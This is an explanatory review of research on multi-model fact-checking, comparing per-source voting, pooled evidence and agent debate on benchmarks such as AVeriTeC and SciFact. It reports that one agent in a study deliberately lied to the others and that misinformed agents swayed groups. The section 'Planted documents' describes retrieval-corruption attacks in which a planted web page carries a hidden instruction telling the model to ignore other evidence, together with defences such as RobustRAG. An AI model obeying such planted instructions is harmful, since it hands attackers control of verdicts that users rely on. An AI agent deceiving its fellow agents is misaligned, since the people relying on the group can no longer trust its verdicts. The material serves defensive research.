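Models can vote unanimously for a wrong verdict because they all rely on the same bad evidence. One remedy is to give each voter a different source, such as an article or a database, and count the verdicts. The alternative is *pooling*, which puts all the evidence into one prompt for a single model. Reading sources separately protects well against a few bad documents, but it can miss answers that depend on several documents, and it gives extra votes to any falsehood that many sites have copied.

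### What a single source can't show

Suppose the claim is that a mayor gave a contract to a relative's company. One article names the company that won the contract, and another identifies its owner as the mayor's brother. A reader with both articles can return "supported", but two voters with one article each should both return "not enough information", and no way of counting their votes gives the right verdict. Griffith's claim about US emissions poses the same problem.

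Separate reading helps when a misleading document would otherwise influence how the model reads the rest. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each document to a separate copy of a model. An aggregator model summarised the copies' answers, and the copies could then revise their answers over up to three rounds. On FaithEval, a set of questions with contradictory documents, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B to 43.1%, from 27.3% when it read all the documents together. Accuracy was already 37.8% after the first round, before any copy had seen the others' answers, so most of the gain did not come from discussion.

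The gain was much smaller (32.6% to 34.4%) on RAMDocs, a harder set that includes false documents, irrelevant documents and questions with several right answers. When Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents per question, accuracy with pooled reading fell by 46%. Accuracy with separate reading also fell but stayed higher.

The aggregator receives explanations as well as answers, so this is not quite a vote by source. Unlike a count of verdicts, it could be used to infer that the mayor's brother won the contract if the two explanations mentioned the necessary facts.

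### Ten articles vote on a health claim

Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, built a system that does count verdicts. GPT-4o picks out two key terms in a health claim and writes five search queries. The system runs them through the Brave search engine, removes duplicate results and keeps ten articles. GPT-4o then assesses each article in three ways:

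- Relevance, r, is 1 if the article covers both key terms and 0 otherwise.
- Weight, w, runs from 0 to 6, with one point each for a problem statement, an experimental setup, findings, statistical significance, limitations and results.
- The verdict, v, is +1 if the article supports the claim and −1 if it refutes it.

The agreement score is

σ = Σ r·w·v / Σ r·w

and it runs from −1 (all the weight is against the claim) to +1 (all the weight supports it). The system returns "supported" at 0.7 or above and "refuted" at −0.7 or below. Anything in between goes to a debate between two copies of the model, with a third as judge.

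Suppose five articles are relevant. Three support the claim, with weights of 6, 5 and 4, and two refute it, with weights of 2 and 3. The score is (6 + 5 + 4 − 2 − 3) / 20 = 0.5, so the claim goes to debate, although a simple majority vote would have accepted it. A score of 0.7 requires one side to hold 85% of the weight. Without the refuting article of weight 3, the score would be 13/17, or 0.76, and the system would accept the claim without debate.

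The weight measures whether an article is laid out like a scientific paper, which is a rough guide to whether the article is right. A badly run trial with all six parts gets the full weight, while a health agency's plain-language advice may get almost none. The verdict also has no neutral option, so any article with a weight above 0 that mentions both terms gets a vote, even if it never addresses the claim.

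Chen and colleagues tested the system on three sets of health claims, each labelled either supported or refuted:

| | SciFact (188 claims) | TREC-Health (113 claims) | HealthFC (327 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, vote alone | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Macro-F1, vote plus debate on disputed claims | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Share of claims that the vote settled | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |
| Macro-F1 on the claims that the vote settled | 92.0 | 88.6 | 84.0 |

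Agreement between articles was a useful signal. The vote scored much higher on the claims it settled than on all claims, so it must have scored considerably lower on the disputed ones. But it also settled some claims wrongly, and those never reached the debate. On HealthFC, an F1 of 84 suggests that roughly one settled verdict in six was wrong.

Adding the debate helped on two sets and hurt on SciFact, where it handled 66 claims. The 2.4-point drop there means only a few extra wrong verdicts. Chen and colleagues ran each system three times and reported the best run, so the scores are somewhat inflated and small differences may be noise. StepByStep, a rival system in which a model repeatedly asks questions and searches for answers, scored 87.8 on SciFact and came within 1.4 points of the full system on the other two sets.

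The study can't show whether voting by source worked better than pooling the articles. That comparison would require one model to read the same ten articles together, but StepByStep finds its own evidence. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the weighted vote with an unweighted one.

### Three databases and a reversed claim

*Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that draws on Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed, and Google. The system pools the most relevant sentences from each source and has one model choose a verdict, so the sources do not vote. It also runs the model on each source separately, but only to show users how the model's confidence varies between sources.

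The system searches for each claim twice, once as written and once negated, because a search for a rumour in its own words may mostly return pages that repeat it. With Google, adding the negated search raised accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set, by 1.7 percentage points on average. The average gain was 0.8 points with PubMed and close to zero with Wikipedia, excluding one Wikipedia result that looks like a copying error in the paper.

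Some of these gains may come from wording the second search differently rather than from finding opposing evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight, and the "negated" version is that 95% of it is not, which means the same thing. Any rephrased query might help in the same way.

Pooling the three sources had mixed effects. The table averages the accuracy of the five models that Biswas and Uzuner tested. LIAR contains political claims with six possible labels, and PubHealth contains health claims with four:

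| Evidence | SciFact | AVeriTeC | LIAR | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia alone | 42% | 31% | 23% | 31% |
| PubMed alone | 60% | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| Google alone | 60% | 43% | 40% | 50% |
| All three pooled | 60% | 48% | 30% | 50% |

Combining sources gave consistent gains only over the weaker sources, although Biswas and Uzuner describe the gains as consistent. Compared with using Google alone, combining sources helped on AVeriTeC, mostly because of two of the five models. It made almost no difference on SciFact and PubHealth, and it lowered every model's score on LIAR by about ten points. PubMed contains little that is relevant to political claims like those in LIAR, but the system adds its best-matching sentences anyway, and they probably distract the model.

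A plain vote by source might not have done better on LIAR, since two weak voters could outvote Google. A relevance test like the one in Chen and colleagues' system seems more promising, because it can exclude a source that contains nothing about the claim. But such a test also carries a risk. Zhou and Lin's panel wrongly rejected many true claims when a poor search returned text that did not address them.

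The models were more confident when all three sources led to the same verdict. Biswas and Uzuner do not report whether those verdicts were also more accurate. The sources also overlap, since a Google search can return Wikipedia pages and PubMed abstracts.

### When the votes are copies

Two websites with the same information are not independent if one copied it from the other, or if both copied it from the same press release. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. The first two sources correctly place one of them, Dewitt, at Microsoft Research. The third wrongly gives the University of Wisconsin, and the other two copied it. Because of the copying, a plain vote is wrong about three of the five people, including Dewitt, whom it places at Wisconsin by three votes to two.

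Their method looks for copying in shared mistakes. Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, there are n possible wrong answers, and a copier takes each answer from the other source with probability c. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, the probability is

cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the probability that two sources make the same mistake is 16.1% if one copies the other, compared with 0.4% if they are independent. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because two accurate sources often agree anyway.

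The method then reduces a copier's vote to 1 − c, the probability that it found the answer on its own. In the example, Wisconsin gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 votes, and Microsoft Research wins with 2. Dong and colleagues need the right answers to find the mistakes, but they need to know who copied to find the right answers, so they estimate each in turn and repeat.

This is harder to apply to a true-or-false claim, which has only one wrong verdict (n = 1), so a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only about 4. A fact-checking system would do better to look for shared details, such as the same misspelled name or wrong date. It would also need many earlier claims to compare two sites, and it may have none for a site that appeared last week.

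Copied sources can also push a claim past a strict threshold like the one in Chen and colleagues' system. Suppose eight health sites, each with a weight of 5, rewrite one press release about a supplement, and one independent review with a weight of 6 refutes the press release's claim. The score is (40 − 6) / 46 = 0.74, so the system accepts the claim without a debate. If it counted the press release once, the score would be (5 − 6) / 11 = −0.09, and the claim would go to debate. Removing duplicate search results may not prevent this, because the eight pages have different addresses and wording.

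Sources can be dependent even if none copied from another. All ten articles in that system come from one search engine, which answers queries written by one model. If the engine ranks popular pages above careful ones, or the model words its queries as if the claim were true, most of the ten may be biased in the same direction.

Pooling does not avoid the problem, because models also respond to repetition within a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or organisation. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. Most of the models favoured the agency, until the researchers repeated the user's table:

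| How the social media table appeared | Average shift in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, under two different usernames | 33.9 points |
| Twice, under the same username | 30.0 points |
| Once, under two usernames | 6.2 points |

Repeated text influenced the models far more than the number of people posting it. One user posting the same thing twice had nearly as much effect as two users posting it, and all 13 models came to prefer the repeated table.

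Instructing the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Schuster and colleagues used invented facts in identical tables and made the models choose between two answers, so the effect may be smaller with ordinary articles. They also point out that removing duplicates, which would be easy in their experiment, is hard with real documents.

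### Planted documents

Someone who wants to mislead a fact-checking system can publish a page for it to find. The page may contain a false statement or a hidden instruction to the model, such as to ignore the other documents. If the model judges all the evidence together, one such page can determine the verdict.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer drawn from it. If the possible answers are fixed in advance, as verdicts are, planted passages can't change the result of a plain vote as long as the winner's lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

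For example, suppose a system retrieves ten passages and one is planted. If the nine genuine ones produce five votes for "refuted", three for "supported" and one abstention, the planted passage can raise "supported" only to four. On multiple-choice questions about current events, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of questions, whatever the tenth passage contained. The guarantee covers only tampering, so if most of the genuine passages are wrong, the vote will be wrong even without an attack.

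Open-ended answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" must be treated as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords. On open-ended questions, a planted instruction made Llama 2 7B return the attacker's answer 97% of the time when it read the passages together and 12% with RobustRAG.

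Passages can also go to the model in small groups, which lets it combine facts from several documents. But one planted passage then spoils a whole group, and fewer groups remain to outvote it. Ten passages in groups of three, for example, give only four votes.

Later tests confirmed the protection but also found a cost. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about current events, with and without a planted instruction among ten search results:

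| Correct answers | Nothing planted | Planted in the top result | Planted in the last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reading | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

RobustRAG lost six points when nothing was planted. It lost far more when writing short biographies, scoring 61 out of 100 compared with 81 for pooled reading, because a list of common keywords leaves out much of what the documents contain.

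ReliabilityRAG reads documents separately to choose among them, then reads the chosen ones together to answer. The model first answers from each document alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that set to a single model to answer from. This kept the biography score at 80 with nothing planted and at 78 or 79 with a planted instruction.

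This way of selecting documents has a serious drawback for fact-checking. It treats a contradiction as a sign that a document is bad, but some claims deserve the verdict "conflicting evidence" because good documents disagree about them. On Griffith's claim, the system could easily discard the one document about the rise in 2018 and return "supported".

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, found that the cost of isolating passages depends heavily on the model. They planted false passages in 20% of the search results:

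| Correct answers | Natural Questions: nothing planted | Natural Questions: 20% planted | HotpotQA: nothing planted | HotpotQA: 20% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pooled | 61% | 26% | 55% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Vicuna-7B, pooled | 67% | 31% | 55% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 44% | 31% |

Without an attack, isolation did not lower Mistral's scores, but it lowered Vicuna's by 19 points on Natural Questions and 11 on HotpotQA. The smaller loss on HotpotQA is surprising because its questions require combining facts from several documents. RobustRAG may avoid part of the expected loss because its final prompt can combine keywords from different passages, which a plain count of verdicts would not do. These models are small and old, and they were tested on answering questions instead of checking claims, so the exact losses may differ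 for newer models or for detecting misinformation.

RobustRAG was also slow in this test, taking about 26 seconds per question, compared with about 6 seconds for the method Tan and colleagues propose. Their method compares numerical representations of the passages in groups of three, picks a group close to most of the others, and has the model answer only from that group. With eight passages there are 56 possible groups. One planted passage leaves 35 groups clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee no longer applies.

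All these defences assume that planted documents are a minority. RobustRAG's guarantee disappears when half the passages are planted, and a network of sites that all publish the same falsehood could reach that share on an obscure topic. In the Euronews test, several chatbots linked to one network of Russian sites. If each site has its own vote, such a network gets as many votes as it has pages in the search results. Counting it as one source requires information about who runs the sites, which their verdicts on a single claim don't provide.

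## Should the voters discuss the claim before they vote?

When each voter has read only part of the evidence, as in the example of the mayor's brother, discussion might lead them to the right answer, but counting their verdicts cannot. Discussion can also correct a voter who misread a source. However, voters who read one another's arguments may start making the same errors, and a majority vote relies on voters erring separately. Discussion seldom did clearly better than a plain vote when researchers gave both the same amount of computation, although one test on real claims favours discussion.

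### The main forms

In the simplest form of discussion, several agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A majority vote on the last answers then decides. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests three versions of this. In the first, each agent reads all the other agents' answers. In the second, each reads only some of them. In the third, a central agent reads all the answers and writes the updated one.

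Other systems assign two debaters to opposite sides, regardless of what they would have concluded on their own, and a moderator reads the exchange and gives the verdict. The Tribunal also has opposing roles, but a program derives its verdict. A leader can instead put the question to the members and, if they disagree, ask them to justify or reconsider their answers until they reach a consensus.

Peers vote after the discussion, so the group can outvote one member's mistake, but it can't if a moderator or leader decides alone.

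### When a good argument beats a count

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a debate reached the correct verdict after a vote had not. The claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require anyone to give medical care to a baby that survives an abortion. Parliament had rejected an amendment to add such a duty, and a panel of three voters took this as support for the claim, although one of them had noticed a provision requiring medical care. In a debate over the same evidence, the debater opposing the claim quoted the provision and argued that the amendment had failed because it was redundant. The moderator correctly judged the claim refuted.

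Discussion can also spread an incorrect reason, and this is a greater risk when voters are usually right, because a lone dissenter is then more likely to be wrong. If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, exactly one is right on 18.9% of claims, and a persuasive argument could correct the majority on those. But exactly one is wrong on 44.1% of claims, where a persuasive argument could turn a correct majority into a wrong one. If a lone correct voter persuades the others 40% of the time and a lone mistaken voter does so 20% of the time, discussion corrects the majority on 7.6% of claims and misleads it on 8.8%. The group is then slightly less accurate than if it had voted without discussion, even though correct arguments are twice as persuasive.

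A lone dissenter in a good panel is usually wrong. For discussion to fix as many errors as it causes, correct arguments must therefore be p/(1 − p) times as persuasive as wrong ones, where p is the voters' accuracy. That is 2.3 times at 70% accuracy and 9 times at 90%. Shared errors would change these figures but wouldn't remove the basic difficulty.

Discussion also makes agreement harder to interpret, because three matching verdicts may all rest on one model's argument. A system that uses unanimity to decide when to abstain should therefore record the verdicts before the discussion.

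### Why accuracy can stay level

Choi and colleagues model what happens if agents simply count one another's answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, itself included. If the right answer has weight α out of a total of A, and c of the n answers that the agent reads are right, its new probability of being right is

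(α + c) / (A + n)

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answers are right, each agent's chance of being right rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. On average three of the five are right, which gives 9/15, the same 60% they started with.

In this model, an agent's probability of being right is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. A particular debate may move the group toward the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

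Discussion can still change the accuracy of the final vote. In this example, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion and 67.5% after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time, but their beliefs are now correlated, so the majority vote corrects fewer of their errors.

The proof assumes that each agent reads others who are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds for identical agents who all read one another, and Choi and colleagues extend the result to the average belief of a mixed group. More importantly, the proof assumes that an agent responds to how many others gave an answer, not to how good their reasons are. Supporters of debate expect correct reasons to be more persuasive, an advantage the model leaves out. The proof therefore shows that debate needs such an advantage, but only experiments can show whether one exists.

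In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat over the rounds. They gave five copies of a small model seven sets of questions on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense:

| Average accuracy over seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
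| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent rewrites the answer, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote came first with both models and was also cheaper. It needs five answers, whereas five agents who revise twice write fifteen.

The arithmetic problems exaggerate the vote's lead over debate for Qwen. The vote got 99% of them right, while the two-round debate got 76%, less than a single agent's 81%. A neutral process would not easily cause such a loss. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points without arithmetic. It is fair to say that the vote explains most of the gain, but debate did better on some sets, including medicine for Qwen.

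Choi and colleagues also tried to give correct answers an advantage. When they locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. No real system can do this, because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance. In a usable version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's two-round average to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

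Later papers try other ways to gain the missing advantage. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models so that their private critique of a debate tends to favour the truth, and *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) lets a leader control the answer while the others only criticise it. Both prove that accuracy can rise on average, but the proofs assume that the training or the criticism moves models towards the correct answer often enough.

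### Debate and voting on the same budget

A debate produces many answers, so part of its gain over one model may come from the extra attempts. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, controlled for this with 23 open-weight models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Across four sets of maths and general-knowledge questions, average accuracy was 80.4% for a single agent, 84.4% for the debate and 84.8% for the vote. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents reread one another's text.

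Debate also did no better than voting when the team combined different models. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models.

In these tests, discussion corrected more answers than it made wrong, and mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they began with. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. One likely reason is that agents that see the other answers move toward the most common one, which a vote would have returned anyway.

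Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that may affect other studies. Long debates exceeded some models' input limits, and the software dropped the excess text without warning. Debate scored 1.8 points lower than the vote before they fixed this, and about the same afterwards.

A few comparisons favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o identified unstated product attributes correctly 87.9% of the time with debate and 86.7% with a vote, using ten calls for each method. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a very small average lead for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Pavlíček and colleagues cite another study in which debate scored 1.3 points higher than a vote at equal computing time, a difference within the study's margin of error. None of these tests involved checking public claims.

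### DebateCV: two debaters and a moderator

The strongest case for debate in fact-checking comes from DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues. One debater supports the claim and the other opposes it, using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments, then either continues the debate or, if neither side has anything new, gives a verdict.

He and colleagues tested the system on the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC, with either the evidence that human annotators had gathered or evidence from an automatic search:

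| Accuracy | Annotators' evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o, vote of three | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o, two agents cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| DebateCV, GPT-4o as untrained moderator | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked once | 61.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vote of three | 62.0% | 40.2% |
| DebateCV, Llama as untrained moderator | 68.6% | 53.4% |
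| Llama trained on verdicts, no debate | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| DebateCV, Llama as trained moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% |

Without training, the debate beat the GPT-4o vote by 4.6 points with good evidence and by 3 points with retrieved evidence. The debate used about a third more tokens but cost less, at $0.021 per claim against $0.028, because the debaters were copies of the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. The vote could have cost about $0.019, though, since three separate readings cost $0.0062 each and a program can count the verdicts for almost nothing.

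This is one of the few comparisons of debate and voting on real claims at similar cost, and debate did better. But voting may have been a weak baseline. With Llama and retrieved evidence, it scored five points lower than asking the same model once, which is odd because the vote combined three readings by that model. The two cooperating agents scored within a point of the debate, so debate's advantage over voting may have little to do with taking opposite sides.

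The final system beat the best earlier one, a Llama model trained on AVeriTeC verdicts, by 3 points with the annotators' evidence and 1.8 with retrieved evidence. Most of the improvement over untrained Llama came from training, which raised accuracy from 61.4% to 80.4% without debate. He and colleagues did not test a vote among several runs of the trained Llama, which might have been as accurate as the debate.

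The training may have partly taught the moderator how common each label is. Without any evidence, DebateCV with the trained moderator was still right on 65% of the claims, while answering "refuted" every time would be right on 61%. The untrained debates with retrieved evidence were right less often than that.

The untrained moderator also gave more neutral verdicts. With retrieved evidence, the rate at which Llama wrongly answered "conflicting evidence" rose from 12.6% when asked once to 26.2% as moderator, and the rate for "not enough evidence" rose from 4.5% to 9.4%. He and colleagues suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The format probably contributes too, because the moderator is given a case for both sides of every claim, even when all the evidence supports one side.

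To correct this, they had the system debate 3,068 claims with known answers. They trained the moderator on its correct verdicts, then on pairs that each matched a wrong verdict with a corrected one. Unwarranted neutral verdicts fell to 1.5% for "conflicting evidence" and 2.0% for "not enough evidence". He and colleagues do not report how often the trained moderator still recognises evidence that does conflict, and a moderator could reach a low rate of unwarranted verdicts by rarely using the "conflicting evidence" label.

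### CARP: opposing teams of different models

In DebateCV, both debaters run on the same model. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) puts different models on each side. Its system, CARP, splits a claim into parts, searches for evidence in several steps and plans the order of the checks. A support team and a refutation team then make their cases, read each other's statements and may revise their positions. A separate moderator gives the verdict.

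The tests of CARP used claims that require combining facts from Wikipedia, including 4,000 from the HOVER dataset that need two to four articles each. When it had to find its own evidence, CARP with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 beat the best earlier system on each dataset by 0.5 to 2.4 points of macro-F1. Those earlier systems ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, which could explain a lead of that size.

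A better test of the discussion is to remove it. Without the opposing teams, a version of CARP with two small models scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower. In the reduced system, individual models decided from the same plan and documents, so it also made fewer attempts at each claim. Lo and colleagues did not compare CARP with a vote that used the same amount of computation, and a vote among the models' separate verdicts might recover some of the lost points.

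Adding Claude to GPT-4o raised the score by about a point when the system had retrieved evidence to settle disagreements, but lowered it by three to four points without evidence. When the models disagreed, the moderator tended to return "refuted", which made it reject more true claims. CARP has no neutral label and counts inconclusive claims as refuted, so its moderator had no other cautious verdict to choose. If most of the claims a detector checks are false, this bias would do less harm than PROClaim's rule, which counts inconclusive verdicts as support.

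### A leader who seeks consensus

The open-weight system by Kula and Tamajka, which was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.2 on Polish disinformation, bases its discussion on how human annotators settle disagreements. All three members get the same prompt, so that their differences come from the models themselves. They can see the whole discussion but contribute only when the leader asks. Like the health-claim system, it debates only disputed cases, so it can't correct an error that every member makes at the start.

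The system had to decide which of 318 English statements were worth fact-checking, and it was right 80% of the time. LLaMA-3.1-405B alone was right 72% of the time and GPT-4o mini 79%, so the system's lead over GPT-4o mini was about three statements. Kula and Tamajka found cases in the transcripts where members changed their opinions after reading the others', but they do not report how often this led to a correct answer. They also did not compare discussion with a vote, although every discussion began with three separate answers that they could have counted.

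### Three roles reading the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three copies of a newer model, GPT-5.5, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Each copy judged separately whether a text supported a claim, then read the others' arguments and could revise its verdict. A fixed rule returned any verdict that at least two shared. The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, each run in all six speaking orders.

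Compared with a single GPT-5 mini, the panel was 8.5 points more accurate on VitaminC, a set of claims about small edits to Wikipedia, and 4.4 points less accurate on SciFact. It was also reliably more accurate, by 2 points, on a set of combined claims, and the other three differences could be due to chance. These results can't isolate the effect of debate, as Ji acknowledges, because the single judge was a different model. When Ji compared the panel with a reasoning model instead, the panel was slightly less accurate on VitaminC. The study also doesn't compare the panel with a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

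The panel's second-round arguments were mostly close in meaning to what the agents had read in the first round. The advocate and the domain expert tended to err on the same claims (φ = 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the set). On WiCE, the set of claims from Wikipedia, the skeptic's errors were much less correlated with the advocate's (φ = 0.29), but the other two agents could outvote it. Ji concludes that discussion mostly made the panel more lenient or stricter without adding evidence. This shift helps when it offsets an existing bias and hurts otherwise.

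Speaking order also affected accuracy, which cannot happen when the models vote separately. The first speaker tended to pull the panel toward the verdict its role favoured. On SciFact, accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% when only the order changed.

One of Ji's experiments does favour discussion. On WiCE, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the agents could read the full first round and 78.8% when they could not. All the agents used the same model and evidence in both conditions, so reading the earlier arguments seems to have helped.

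Discussion could help more if the members looked for new evidence between rounds. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), two debaters with different search tools write new queries in response to each other. If they still disagree after the last round, a judge decides the verdict. The debate can end early once they agree, so if both tools return the same false report, the debaters could still settle on the wrong verdict.

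### When a member has false information

A model may mistake a false source for a true one and argue from it in the discussion. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* by giving some or all of the agents a false passage relevant to the question. In one test, five agents running the same model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) discussed common-sense questions from WinoGrande, then voted or took the last speaker's answer. Accuracy was 75% to 87% when no agent had the false passage and 37% to 58% when all five did, depending on the model and on how the group decided. The test used only questions for which two models had confirmed that the passage pointed to the wrong answer, so ordinary misinformation may do less harm.

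For groups of three, Becker and colleagues also took a vote among three answers written separately, with the same number of false passages as in the debate. This controls for the possibility that a group resists misinformation only because most of its members never saw it. When one agent had the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on questions of moral judgement it was 7 to 12 points worse. In a debate, the misinformed agent can persuade the other two, who would otherwise outvote it.

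When two or all three agents had the false passage, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. A vote is unlikely to be right when most of the voters are misinformed, while a discussion gives them another chance to reject the passage. This suggests that discussion is most useful when a rumour has misled most of the panel. But the gain was inconsistent for Llama, and when all three agents had the false passage, debate still did much worse than a single agent without it. The debates also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the vote.

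Misinformed agents had more influence because they disagreed with the others more often and because some of them spoke last, not because they were unusually persuasive. The others adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in groups that voted, and did no measurable harm when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote did not help.

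Deliberate deception did more damage in *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each agent had seen only some of the moves, and no group had a correct majority before talking. Discussion should be most valuable in this situation, and honest groups did reach a correct majority in 72.5% of runs. When one agent who had seen the last move lied about it, only 14.2% of runs ended with a correct majority among the other four. The groups ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5, and all three models did much worse with a deceiver.

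Most of the damage occurred as soon as the agents shared their accounts. The three rounds of discussion that followed raised the share of correct majorities in honest groups by 10.8 points. In groups with a deceiver, discussion mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the wrong location, and the share of wrong majorities rose by 15.8 points.

A witness's false account continued to mislead the other agents after the witness left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining agents reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs when the witness had given no account, but in only 37 when it had given a false one. Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. The observers prevented 90% of the wrong majorities but did not increase the number of correct ones.

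The agents in these two studies answered benchmark questions or followed invented stories rather than fact-checking public claims, and in the stories they had no outside source to consult. A fact-checking group can return to the documents, and the Tribunal's program already rejects quotations that do not appear in them. That check would expose an invented quotation, but not a real quotation from a false article. Yan and colleagues recommend that systems track where each piece of evidence came from, so that one report repeated by several agents does not look like several reports.

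## How can one tell whether a panel is worth its cost?

A panel costs several times as much as one model, and most tests on fact-checking are too small to show whether the extra spending improves accuracy. Larger comparisons on other tasks have had mixed results. Anyone considering a panel therefore has to test it on the claims they want to check.

### Votes in medicine, law and abstract screening

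In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, nearly all multiple choice. A majority vote was right on 88.0%, and the best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on 88.3%. That difference could easily be chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much as Qwen alone. At least one model was right on 96.5% of the questions, so choosing a correct answer whenever a model gave one would have raised accuracy by about 8 points.

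They also tried every smaller panel. The best had four models, scored 89.4% and cost 3.1 times as much as Qwen alone. No method of choosing members could have achieved more than this gain of 1.1 points, because they picked the best of about 4,000 combinations using the same questions they scored it on.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among fifteen models scored about six points below the best model. Individual models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%, and the vote beat their average by nearly ten points. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the weaker models tended to reinforce one another's mistakes instead of splitting their votes among the three wrong options.

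A smaller medical study, *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), tested five small models on three sets of questions and reports a modest gain from voting. A vote among three of the models averaged 78.9% correct, against 77.7% for the best member, GPT-oss-20B. But that trio was the best of 26 combinations, again chosen using the same questions it was scored on, and a vote among all five models averaged 75.4%. The average also gives a set of 244 questions the same weight as one of 1,273. Over all 2,017 questions, the trio got only about eight more right than GPT-oss-20B.

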